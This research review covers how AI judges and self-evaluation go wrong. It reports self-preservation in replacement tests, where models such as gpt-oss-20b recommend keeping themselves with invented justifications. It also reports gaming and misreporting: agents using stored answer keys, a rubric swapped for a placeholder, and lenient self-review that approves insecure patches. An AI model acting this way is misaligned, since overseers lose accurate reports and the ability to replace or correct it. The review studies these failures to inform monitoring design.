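Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with model judges. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math, with rewards from a fixed judge that received each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the 0.5B model's results on new problems after 150 training steps.

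| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

This model didn't clearly improve even when Wang used the answer key as the reward, so the judges didn't cause its failure to improve, though they did cause its steep falls. A 1.5B model gained 5.4 points when trained with the answer key, but no detectable amount with any judge.

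A model can fool a judge that doesn't resemble it. Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the one from the model's own family was fooled the least. It was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, so a judge's accuracy seems to have mattered more than whether it came from the same family as the model.

There is less evidence about agents that overstate what they have completed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and the system kept the version that scored best. Some agents found stored answer keys and scored 100%, although their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. That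 default happened to be closer to the human average, so the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement.

These systems changed instructions without updating weights, and the inflated figures were scores rather than the agents' claims about themselves. The cases show how selecting by score can reward false success, but they aren't evidence that reinforcement learning teaches agents to boast.

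### One round of self-rewarding training

A model can also supply its own rewards. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on human-written answers and on examples of how to score answers. A round of their training then works as follows:

1. A separate model writes new user requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
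3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, three times, and averages the scores.
4. The researchers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and discard ties.
5. The researchers train the model on these pairs with DPO. The new model then writes and scores the answers in the next round.

Self-preference might seem certain to corrupt the third step, but all four answers are the model's own. If it adds the same bonus b to everything it wrote, the difference between two scores is

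(s₁ + b) − (s₂ + b) = s₁ − s₂.

Both answers in each pair come from the model, so the bonus raises their scores equally and doesn't affect which answer training reinforces, unless it pushes both scores to the maximum. The bonus would matter if the pairs mixed the model's answers with someone else's.

A model's preference for some of its own answers over others doesn't cancel out. It might, for example, prefer familiar wording. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With this reward and β set to 1, the formula for the best policy under RLHF squares the odds between any two answers in each round. If a model starts out giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not that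 answer is right.

The scoring instructions can also add bias. Yuan and colleagues told the model to award one of the five points if an answer was "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". That could push the model further toward typical assistant styles, including those it shares with its competitors.

### What repeated rounds did

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the first self-rewarding round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. Its agreement with human rankings of answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

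The improvement in judging may not last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) measured how often a self-rewarding model agreed with people over four iterations, controlling for answer length, and found rates of 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, examined how errors build up. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions for three rounds and used GPT-5 to check its answers and scores. Without interference, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and the model's agreement with GPT-5 about its answers from 84.8% to 91.1%.

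They then flipped some of the model's correct scores, which lowered the initial agreement to 72.1%. A control run used the same flipped scores in the first round but kept the judge fixed afterwards. By the third round, answer quality had fallen another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the model, but only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed. Retraining the judge each round amplified the errors, and this can happen even if the model doesn't favor its own work.

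Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, got a much worse result with a task that was hard for the model. Qwen3-4B had to answer grade-school math problems without reasoning first, and got about 21% right. It then judged its own answers, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the ones it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. After training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy didn't grow.

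This apparent self-favoring reflects a change in the answers more than a change in the judge's standards. An untrained copy of the model accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. Judges from other families also accepted more of the later wrong answers, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 48% to 57% and Gemma 3 12B from 76% to 92%. Neither had written the answers, so the mistakes must have become more convincing in general. The rise was larger for Qwen than for Llama, so there may also be an effect specific to the model's own judgment.

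The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the models could reason before answering, they got 76–88% right and the gap was only 9–13 points. Self-rewarding is therefore most dangerous on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where developers also have the most to gain from further training.

### Does training make models overconfident?

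A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but gets only 60% right, its calibration error is 30 percentage points.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, used a model's confidence as its reward. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem, and the researchers ranked them by how strongly it preferred each token of the final answer to the next most likely one. They then trained the model on these rankings, either with DPO or by training a reward model and using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison,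 they also applied RLHF with an outside reward model. The table gives the calibration error in points on two sets of math problems.

| Model and problems | Before | RLHF with outside reward model | Self-feedback with PPO | Self-feedback with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 7.4 | 12.7 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 12.2 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 20.8 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
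| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 42.9 | 51.2 | 41.9 | 38.2 |

The outside reward model made calibration worse in all four cases. Self-feedback with PPO had little effect on Gemma's calibration and slightly improved Qwen's, while DPO on the same kind of rankings made calibration worse in three of four cases. Reinforcement learning therefore has no single effect on confidence, and rewarding a model for being confident doesn't necessarily make it overconfident.

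Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. But underconfidence alone can't produce an error larger than the model's accuracy. Qwen got only 47% of the GSM8K problems right after RLHF, so at least some of its 51-point error must be overconfidence.

The researchers also report that self-feedback didn't amplify bias, but they tested for excessive caution, such as refusing harmless requests, and not for self-preference. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the failures of self-rewarding training. When GPT-4o compared answers from models trained on math or commonsense questions with the original models' answers, it preferred the trained models' answers about half the time (51–52%). The researchers warn that repeated training on a model's own confidence could reinforce its peculiar biases and style.

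### Students and their teachers

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher or a related model then judges the student, it may favor the student because the two are similar. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training one copy of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both teachers then compared the two students' answers.

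The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
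| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as the two teachers, the score was close to zero.

The judges seemed to respond to style rather than authorship. Li and colleagues found that the judges could identify their own students' answers only about as well as by guessing. A small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had left recognizable traces in their students' writing. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

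The training method also mattered. The score was 23.6% after SFT on the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% after DPO on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. This suggests that imitation passes on a family's style more effectively than preference training does, though the comparison used only one pair of teachers.

### Biases that come with better answers

Training on a grader's rankings can spread a trait even if the grader tends to choose against it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a Qwen2.5 7B model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without the word 79% of the time. But after PPO or DPO on these rankings, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

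This is an example of the covariance condition. The word spread because the answers that contained it ranked higher, and preference data record which answer won but not why. Changing the grader didn't help, as four outside reward models that also penalized the word still selected for it. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, the bias stopped growing.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward amplified all nine. A model could therefore come to express more concern for its own survival even though no grader was meant to reward that. But the researchers deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. To learn whether it does for self-favoring,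 someone would have to check whether a model's better answers also tend to praise or protect the model.

### What a model takes from its judge

How much a trained habit matters depends on how far it spreads beyond the training questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this spread in 814 training runs. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". They earned 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

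Training with lenient judges made models overconfident. After training with one such judge, Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the model had mostly memorized particular answers that its judge accepted rather than learning a general way to mislead it.

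Training spreads a judge's doubts much further when they concern a whole kind of question. A strict judge rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had previously known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had changed its willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

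The form of answers also carried over to new questions. In all eight runs, a model trained with a grader that rewarded long answers kept writing long ones. A confident tone is also a matter of form, so a model might learn to sound confident from a few graders and do so everywhere. That would make its reports less trustworthy, even if it judged its own work no more favorably than anyone else's.

### Better rewards

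An independent grader prevents some favoritism toward related models, but it doesn't remove mistakes that graders share. Zhou combined judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel still accepted more than half of the wrong answers produced by self-rewarding training. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

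Making the judge write down its own answer before using the model's was much more effective. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first, even though it could see the model's solution throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's solution and accepted only a matching answer. When used as the reward in self-training, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and Zhou found that it made a weak judge of code worse.

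Where a program can check the work, a failed check should override a model judge's approval. In Wahi's revised system, a model judge can reject a change that passed the automatic checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. Wahi also adds test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. Automatic checks can be wrong too. On one set of questions, the answer key that Yue and Vance used marked 37–39% of correct answers wrong, and four of six Qwen models trained with it came to answer "I don't know" to every question.

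A reward can also discourage overconfidence directly. Paying 0.5 for "I don't know" makes an answer worthwhile only if it is more likely right than wrong, whereas a guess always pays if admitting ignorance earns nothing. For an agent that states a probability c of having succeeded, a standard penalty is (1 − c)² if it succeeded and c² if it failed. If its true chance of success is p, the average penalty is

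p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is smallest when c = p. The agent then does best by reporting its real chance of success, so neither boasting nor false modesty pays.

This works only if the reward correctly records which attempts succeeded. If a judge like the one in Zhou's experiment graded the attempts, the penalty would teach a model that is right 20% of the time to report 94% confidence.

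## Leniency toward one's own actions, and the sharing of credit and blame

Coding agents often review their own changes before anyone merges them, and some safety systems have a model rate the risk of an action it has just taken. The model then judges its work in the same conversation that produced it. Khullar and colleagues tested how this affects the judgments of ten models. Their simulated email assistant sometimes cut its risk scores from 9 or 10 to 0.

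### Rating a patch where it was written

The study compared three formats for having a model rate an action. In the baseline, the user pastes an action into a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

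In one experiment, the researchers took real bugs reported in open-source projects and kept those that a weaker model had failed to fix. A model wrote a patch (a change to the code) for each bug and rated how correct the patch was on a ten-point scale. The projects' tests then showed which patches worked.

The researchers measured the quality of the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half:

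AUROC = P(good rated above bad) + ½ × P(tie).

Random ratings give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of good and bad patches gives 1. When the judge rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If we ignore ties, the judge ranked a bad patch above a good one in about 1% of pairs in a new conversation, but in about 11% when it rated each patch right after writing it.

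The AUROC dropped because the extra points went mainly to patches that failed the tests. If a judge had added two points to every patch of its own, the ranking and the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for that by requiring a higher score for approval. Because the extra points were uneven, no change of threshold fully corrects the ratings. Part of the unevenness may be a ceiling effect, since a good patch that already gets a 9 has little room to rise.

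When the patches came from another model, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. The paper's text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, Claude may have been the better judge of code, but that wouldn't explain why ratings of a model's own patches were so much better in a new conversation.

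The leniency also affected decisions. In another test, comments hidden in the code told the model to write something insecure, and the researchers kept only the cases where it did. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on how it rated insecure code.

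The effect was much less reliable for text that the judges hadn't written. Seven of the ten models were harsher on average toward such ethical essays when the essays were presented as their own. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, to 2.42 points harsher, for Gemma 3 27B.

### Saying "you wrote this"

Khullar and colleagues also left insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the stated author. A judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point whether the prompt named the judge itself, another model or nobody as the author. Moving the patch into the judge's own turn had a much larger effect.

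This can be reconciled with the identity experiments, where one line in the system prompt reversed GPT-4o's choices between names. A name can decide a choice when the judge has nothing else to go on, but a patch contains plenty of evidence about its own quality. Ratings in realistic settings shifted only slightly in those experiments and in Anthropic's tests of favoritism toward Claude.

Developers who test a judge by changing only the author's name could therefore miss most of the leniency. They could also miss it by testing the judge on a fixed set of examples from other models, which is a common way to evaluate monitors.

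### Consistency, commitment or recognition

The model may be lenient because it is staying consistent with earlier text. If so, it should be lenient toward anything in its own turn, whoever wrote it. But on coding tasks, the leniency was concentrated where the judge had written the patch and often vanished where it hadn't. However, some models also gave lower risk scores to actions presented as their own in 200 computer-use scenarios that none of them had produced.

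Commitment is a more specific explanation. People often defend a course of action because they chose it. A model's only record of its choices is the conversation, so any commitment has to come from reading it. In the previous-turn format, the researchers pasted in a patch that the model had written in an earlier run. The model was still lenient, so the leniency doesn't require it to have just written the patch.

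If the judge recognizes its own patches, that would explain why they benefit most. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the judge could recognize its patch equally well in the user's message, where it rated the patch accurately.

The best fit to the results is that a model is lenient toward text that both appears in its own turn and reads like something it would write. This doesn't require the model to recognize itself. Another model's patch may look out of place in the judge's turn, which could prompt the judge to examine it more closely. Researchers could test this by putting other models' patches in the judge's turn, using only patches that the judge finds as predictable as its own. If the judge rated those just as leniently as its own, familiarity would be enough to explain the leniency.

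### Errors that models correct only for others

A related effect appears when nobody asks for a rating. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. For example, the user might say that 1 + 1 is 3, or the model's answer might begin that way. Tsui then checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer, and defined

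blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own mistake ÷ success rate after the user's mistake).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 openly available models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

This is weaker evidence of leniency than the patch ratings, because in the patch experiment the user asked for a rating in every format. Here, a user who states a wrong answer invites the model to respond to it, but the model has no instruction to check its own answer while writing it.

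The mistakes were also not the model's own, because Tsui inserted them. In a separate test, Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the rest, so these figures are a lower bound on the share of their own errors they could have caught.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui also computed the average difference in activations between mistakes in the model's turn and the same mistakes in the user's message. Subtracting this vector from the activations at the end of a mistake made the models correct themselves more often, while random vectors of the same size mostly had no effect. A vector computed from grade-school math problems also worked on other sets of problems.

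This is close to a self-favoring representation, since changing the state changes how the model treats what is in its turn. But Tsui says the vector represents the speaker's role in the conversation, not authorship. It might only encode whether the model's job is to continue a text or to respond to one.

Adding the word "Wait" after a mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The added word barely moved the activations along the role vector, so there must be at least two ways to trigger a correction. If one word is enough to get a model to correct itself, the models probably weren't strongly inclined to defend their mistakes.

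### Sticking to an earlier answer

Both effects could make a model too confident in what it has already said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice that supposedly came from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and gave a final answer. In half of the conditions, the researchers recorded the first answer but replaced it with "xx" so that the model could no longer see it.

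Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first choice, but 13.1% of the time when it could. Seeing the choice raised its confidence in that option by about 21 percentage points, although the choice contained no new information about the city.

The researchers checked whether Gemma was just copying its first answer. On a task so easy that it never made mistakes, they replaced that answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when shown the right one, so its response still depended on the question.

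The researchers then told Gemma that the earlier answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). So a statement about authorship mattered here, unlike in the patch ratings. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to trust the answer less. A better control would attach the same warning to Gemma's own answer.

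The models were far from stubborn when someone disagreed with them. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to contrary advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule warrants. In this example, its confidence would drop to about 37% and it would switch. GPT-4o abandoned a visible answer 0.7% of the time when it got no advice and 83.8% of the time when the advice was contrary. An agent like this may approve its own bad patch and then agree at once when a user calls the patch wrong, which general self-regard would not predict.

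### An essay about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o for an effect that psychologists associate with the self. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to ignore the essay and rate him from its broad knowledge.

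After GPT-4o wrote an essay, its ratings moved toward the essay's position. When it was told to write a particular kind of essay, the ratings after the two kinds differed by 3.2 standard deviations. When it was told it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful, they differed by 4.2. The essays' quality, as rated by another model, didn't explain the increase. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human self.

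Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first of these experiments and added conversations in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings still moved toward the essay's position in those conversations, so the model can be swayed by an essay it didn't write.

This removes most of the support for a self-based explanation of the basic shift, but it doesn't explain the effect of choice, which the repeated experiment didn't vary. Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's output. The two prompts also differed in more than freedom, because only one gave a reason for writing the essay. Adding that reason to the order would show how much of the increase came from choice.

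### Blame when a task fails

An agent may also be lenient toward itself by blaming something else for its failures. In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by their character or ability. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for this tendency with 200 invented failures. Half involved an agent and a human user, and half involved an agent that made a plan and another that carried it out.

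GPT-5.1 wrote the incidents so that the fault was debatable. In one, an agent asks another to clean up some code without saying that the code must keep working as before, and the second agent deletes functions that seem unused. Each model read every incident twice, prompted once as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Each time, it had to blame either the agent or something outside the agent, such as vague instructions.

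The table shows how often each model blamed something outside the agent.

| Model | Two agents, judging as the agent | Two agents, judging as a reviewer | Human user, judging as the agent | Human user, judging as a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 35% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61% | 38% | 15% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 68% | 47% | 23% | 8% |
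| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 39% | 45% | 20% |

Every model excused the agent more often when judging as that agent. With two agents, GPT-5.1 excused itself but blamed the other agent in 23 of 100 incidents, and did the reverse in three. Random inconsistency would have made the two counts about equal.

However, this only swaps assigned roles, and none of the models had done the work. The prompts also changed the job. Reviewers are supposed to find faults, so a model might be harsher in that role even toward its own work. A reviewer prompt that described the work as the model's own would separate the effect of ownership from that of the job.

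When a human was involved, the models mostly blamed the agent, whichever role they had. GPT-5.1 did so in both roles in 94% of incidents. An agent that cared mainly about looking good would probably blame the user more often. Training that rewards politeness to users could produce this pattern, but Li and colleagues didn't test its cause.

### Credit and blame in a shared game

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents share credit and blame for real outcomes in a two-player game. Each player chose one of nine locations, and the game sent both to the midpoint. Higher-numbered locations offered more points but a greater risk of attack by a predator. After each round, each player privately rated its own share of the credit for a win or the blame for a loss, from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all its own).

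The researchers ran 400 pairs of agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with prompts that made some bolder than others. They compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Their measure of egocentric bias was

average credit claimed after wins − average blame accepted after losses.

A positive number means a player claims more credit than blame. People averaged +0.081 and agents +0.031, so both had a self-serving bias, but the agents' bias was less than half as large.

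The smaller figure may partly reflect how often the agents answered 0.5. They did so in 74% of rounds, and a player who always answers 0.5 has zero bias by definition. The agents' bias also appeared in different players, as the next table shows.

| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
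| Riskier than the partner's | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Among people, most of the bias came from the safer player, who accepted much less than half the blame. Safer agents divided credit and blame in almost the same way, while riskier agents claimed about two-thirds of the credit and accepted a somewhat smaller share of the blame.

Some of these differences could be fair, since a cautious player can reasonably accept less blame for an attack and a bold one can claim more credit for a large win. But whatever the fair split is, the two players' shares should add up to 1. The averages in the table add up to roughly 1.13 for people's credit and 0.92 for their blame. For agents, the totals are about 1.09 and 1.00. By this rough check, the agents overclaimed credit almost as much as people did, but they accepted all the blame.

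The agents' answers also revealed little about how they played. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences tended to be less biased about credit and blame. This link was weaker in agents and disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers tested only one model, so these results can't show whether agents in general are less self-serving than people.

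### Reviewing in a fresh context

The simplest remedy for leniency is to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a judgment. In the patch experiment, this alone restored the AUROC to 0.99. This takes more computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse what the model has already computed. Developers should also test a judge on its own work, since the leniency may not show up when it judges work by others.

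A fresh context may help less with other kinds of review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors in a total of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Type of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 28.6% |
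| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in the new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not detectably better than a first review there (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both. Song later excluded one run of first reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model.

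Song inserted the errors after Claude wrote the originals. If models are lenient mainly toward their own mistakes, this experiment would underestimate the benefit of a new session. A new session can make a reviewer less lenient, but the reviewer in this experiment still missed almost three-quarters of the errors.

### Which stage of training creates the leniency?

Khullar and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show when the leniency arose. Tsui provides the most evidence about training, though only for the blind spot. Typical SFT examples contain almost no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", probably because people prefer polished answers. Examples written by reasoning models contain dozens of them. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

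SFT can therefore remove most of the blind spot, but this doesn't prove that earlier SFT created it. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better after their own mistakes than after the user's. After a mistake inserted as its own, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 84% of the time with reasoning switched on and 12% with it off. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce leniency toward insecure code, so that leniency and the blind spot may have different causes.

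Only Li and colleagues varied the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with a known cause of failure, either missing documents or bad reasoning by the agent. They started with supervised fine-tuning on examples that weighed both sides before assigning blame, then trained some versions further using reinforcement learning with different rewards. The table shows how often each version excused the agent when judging as that agent but blamed it when judging as a reviewer.

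| Training | Financial questions | Database questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| SFT, then reward for correct answers | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| SFT, then reward for correct blame | 15.9% | 22.8% |
| SFT, then reward for both | 5.4% | 10.2% |

Rewarding only correct answers and rewarding only correct blame each left the model more inconsistent than SFT alone. The first result is what one might expect if reinforcement learning encourages excuses, but the reward for correct blame should have discouraged them. These are single figures for one small model, and its prompts told it to act as a defensive agent or a critical reviewer, so they don't establish that reward selects for self-serving excuses.

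Running the patch test on checkpoints from before and after each stage would be more informative. Each checkpoint would have to write its own patches, because an earlier checkpoint might not show leniency toward patches written by the finished model.

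## How often models protect their own operation in tests

Models defend their own operation often in some tests and almost never in others. When researchers ask a model to advise on its own replacement, the typical model applies a double standard in about 40% of cases. Agents doing ordinary office work take forbidden shortcuts about 5% of the time, and few of those shortcuts protect the agent. The tests measure different things, and some encourage the model to argue for itself.

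### One upgrade, two roles

The role-swap test from Migliarini and colleagues has the cleanest design. Its self-preservation rate is

scenarios where the model says "keep" as the deployed system and "upgrade" as the candidate ÷ all scenarios.

In one scenario, the deployed system scored 75.7% and 60.7% on two coding tests and 80.6% on a reasoning test. The candidate scored 84.4%, 61.6% and 85.8%, an average gain of 4.9 points, near the top of the range. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b played the deployed system, it acknowledged that the candidate was ahead on every test but recommended keeping itself, saying the candidate might fit less well with the company's safety and audit procedures. The prompt didn't mention any such procedures. When the model played the candidate, it recommended the upgrade given the same scores.

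This scenario therefore counts toward the self-preservation rate. It wouldn't have counted if the model had given the same answer both times or had argued against itself in both roles.

Across 1,000 scenarios, the self-preservation rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. It was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. More capable models didn't reliably have lower self-preservation rates. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 on a test of graduate-level science, but its self-preservation rate was 61.3%, compared with 20.3% for GPT-5.1.

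The table shows how often six of the models recommended the upgrade in each role, calculated from the full set of outcomes.

| Model | As the deployed system | As the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 22.6% | 99.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 64.3% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 70.0% |

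The second figure minus the first equals the self-preservation rate minus the rate of reversals in the other direction. For the first five models, those opposite reversals made up at most 1% of scenarios, so the difference is almost entirely self-preservation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they made up 23.7%. It recommended its own replacement more often than its own adoption, a bias against whichever system it was playing that its low self-preservation rate alone doesn't show.

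In a second experiment, which had similar results, Migliarini and colleagues gave models their real names and the published scores of real competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including a version of GPT-5 that scored 68.6% on the science test where Claude scored 83.4%. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected. An agent that accepts a worse replacement is less alarming than one that refuses to be replaced, but its advice about upgrades is no more useful.

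A low rate can also come from confusion. Some small models didn't interpret "your system" as referring to them, and they compared the two systems as an outsider would. The main results exclude these models.

### When the bias appears

In about half of the scenarios, the candidate was ahead by less than two percentage points. The bias was strongest in these scenarios and shrank as the gap grew. When the gain is half a point, a sensible adviser could recommend either system, so even a slight preference can determine the choice. In the role of the deployed system, the models often cited switching costs and proven reliability, which weren't in the prompt, but as candidates they called the same costs negligible.

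The bias persisted when the stakes were higher. In another version, the candidate was no more capable than the deployed system but wrote insecure code less often, and six models still had self-preservation rates of 31–78%.

More reasoning reduced the bias in the models whose reasoning the researchers could vary. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was 69.8% at low reasoning effort, 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. For Qwen3-8B, it was 85.6% with reasoning switched off and 41.6% with it on. Reasoning may help a model recognize that its role shouldn't affect the answer, but it may also help the model guess what the test measures.

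The rate also fell when the prompt said that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one, by 8.7 points for Qwen3-30B Instruct, 16.5 for Qwen3-30B Thinking and 18.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist less when the successor is a continuation of themselves. The test with real names is consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger scores.

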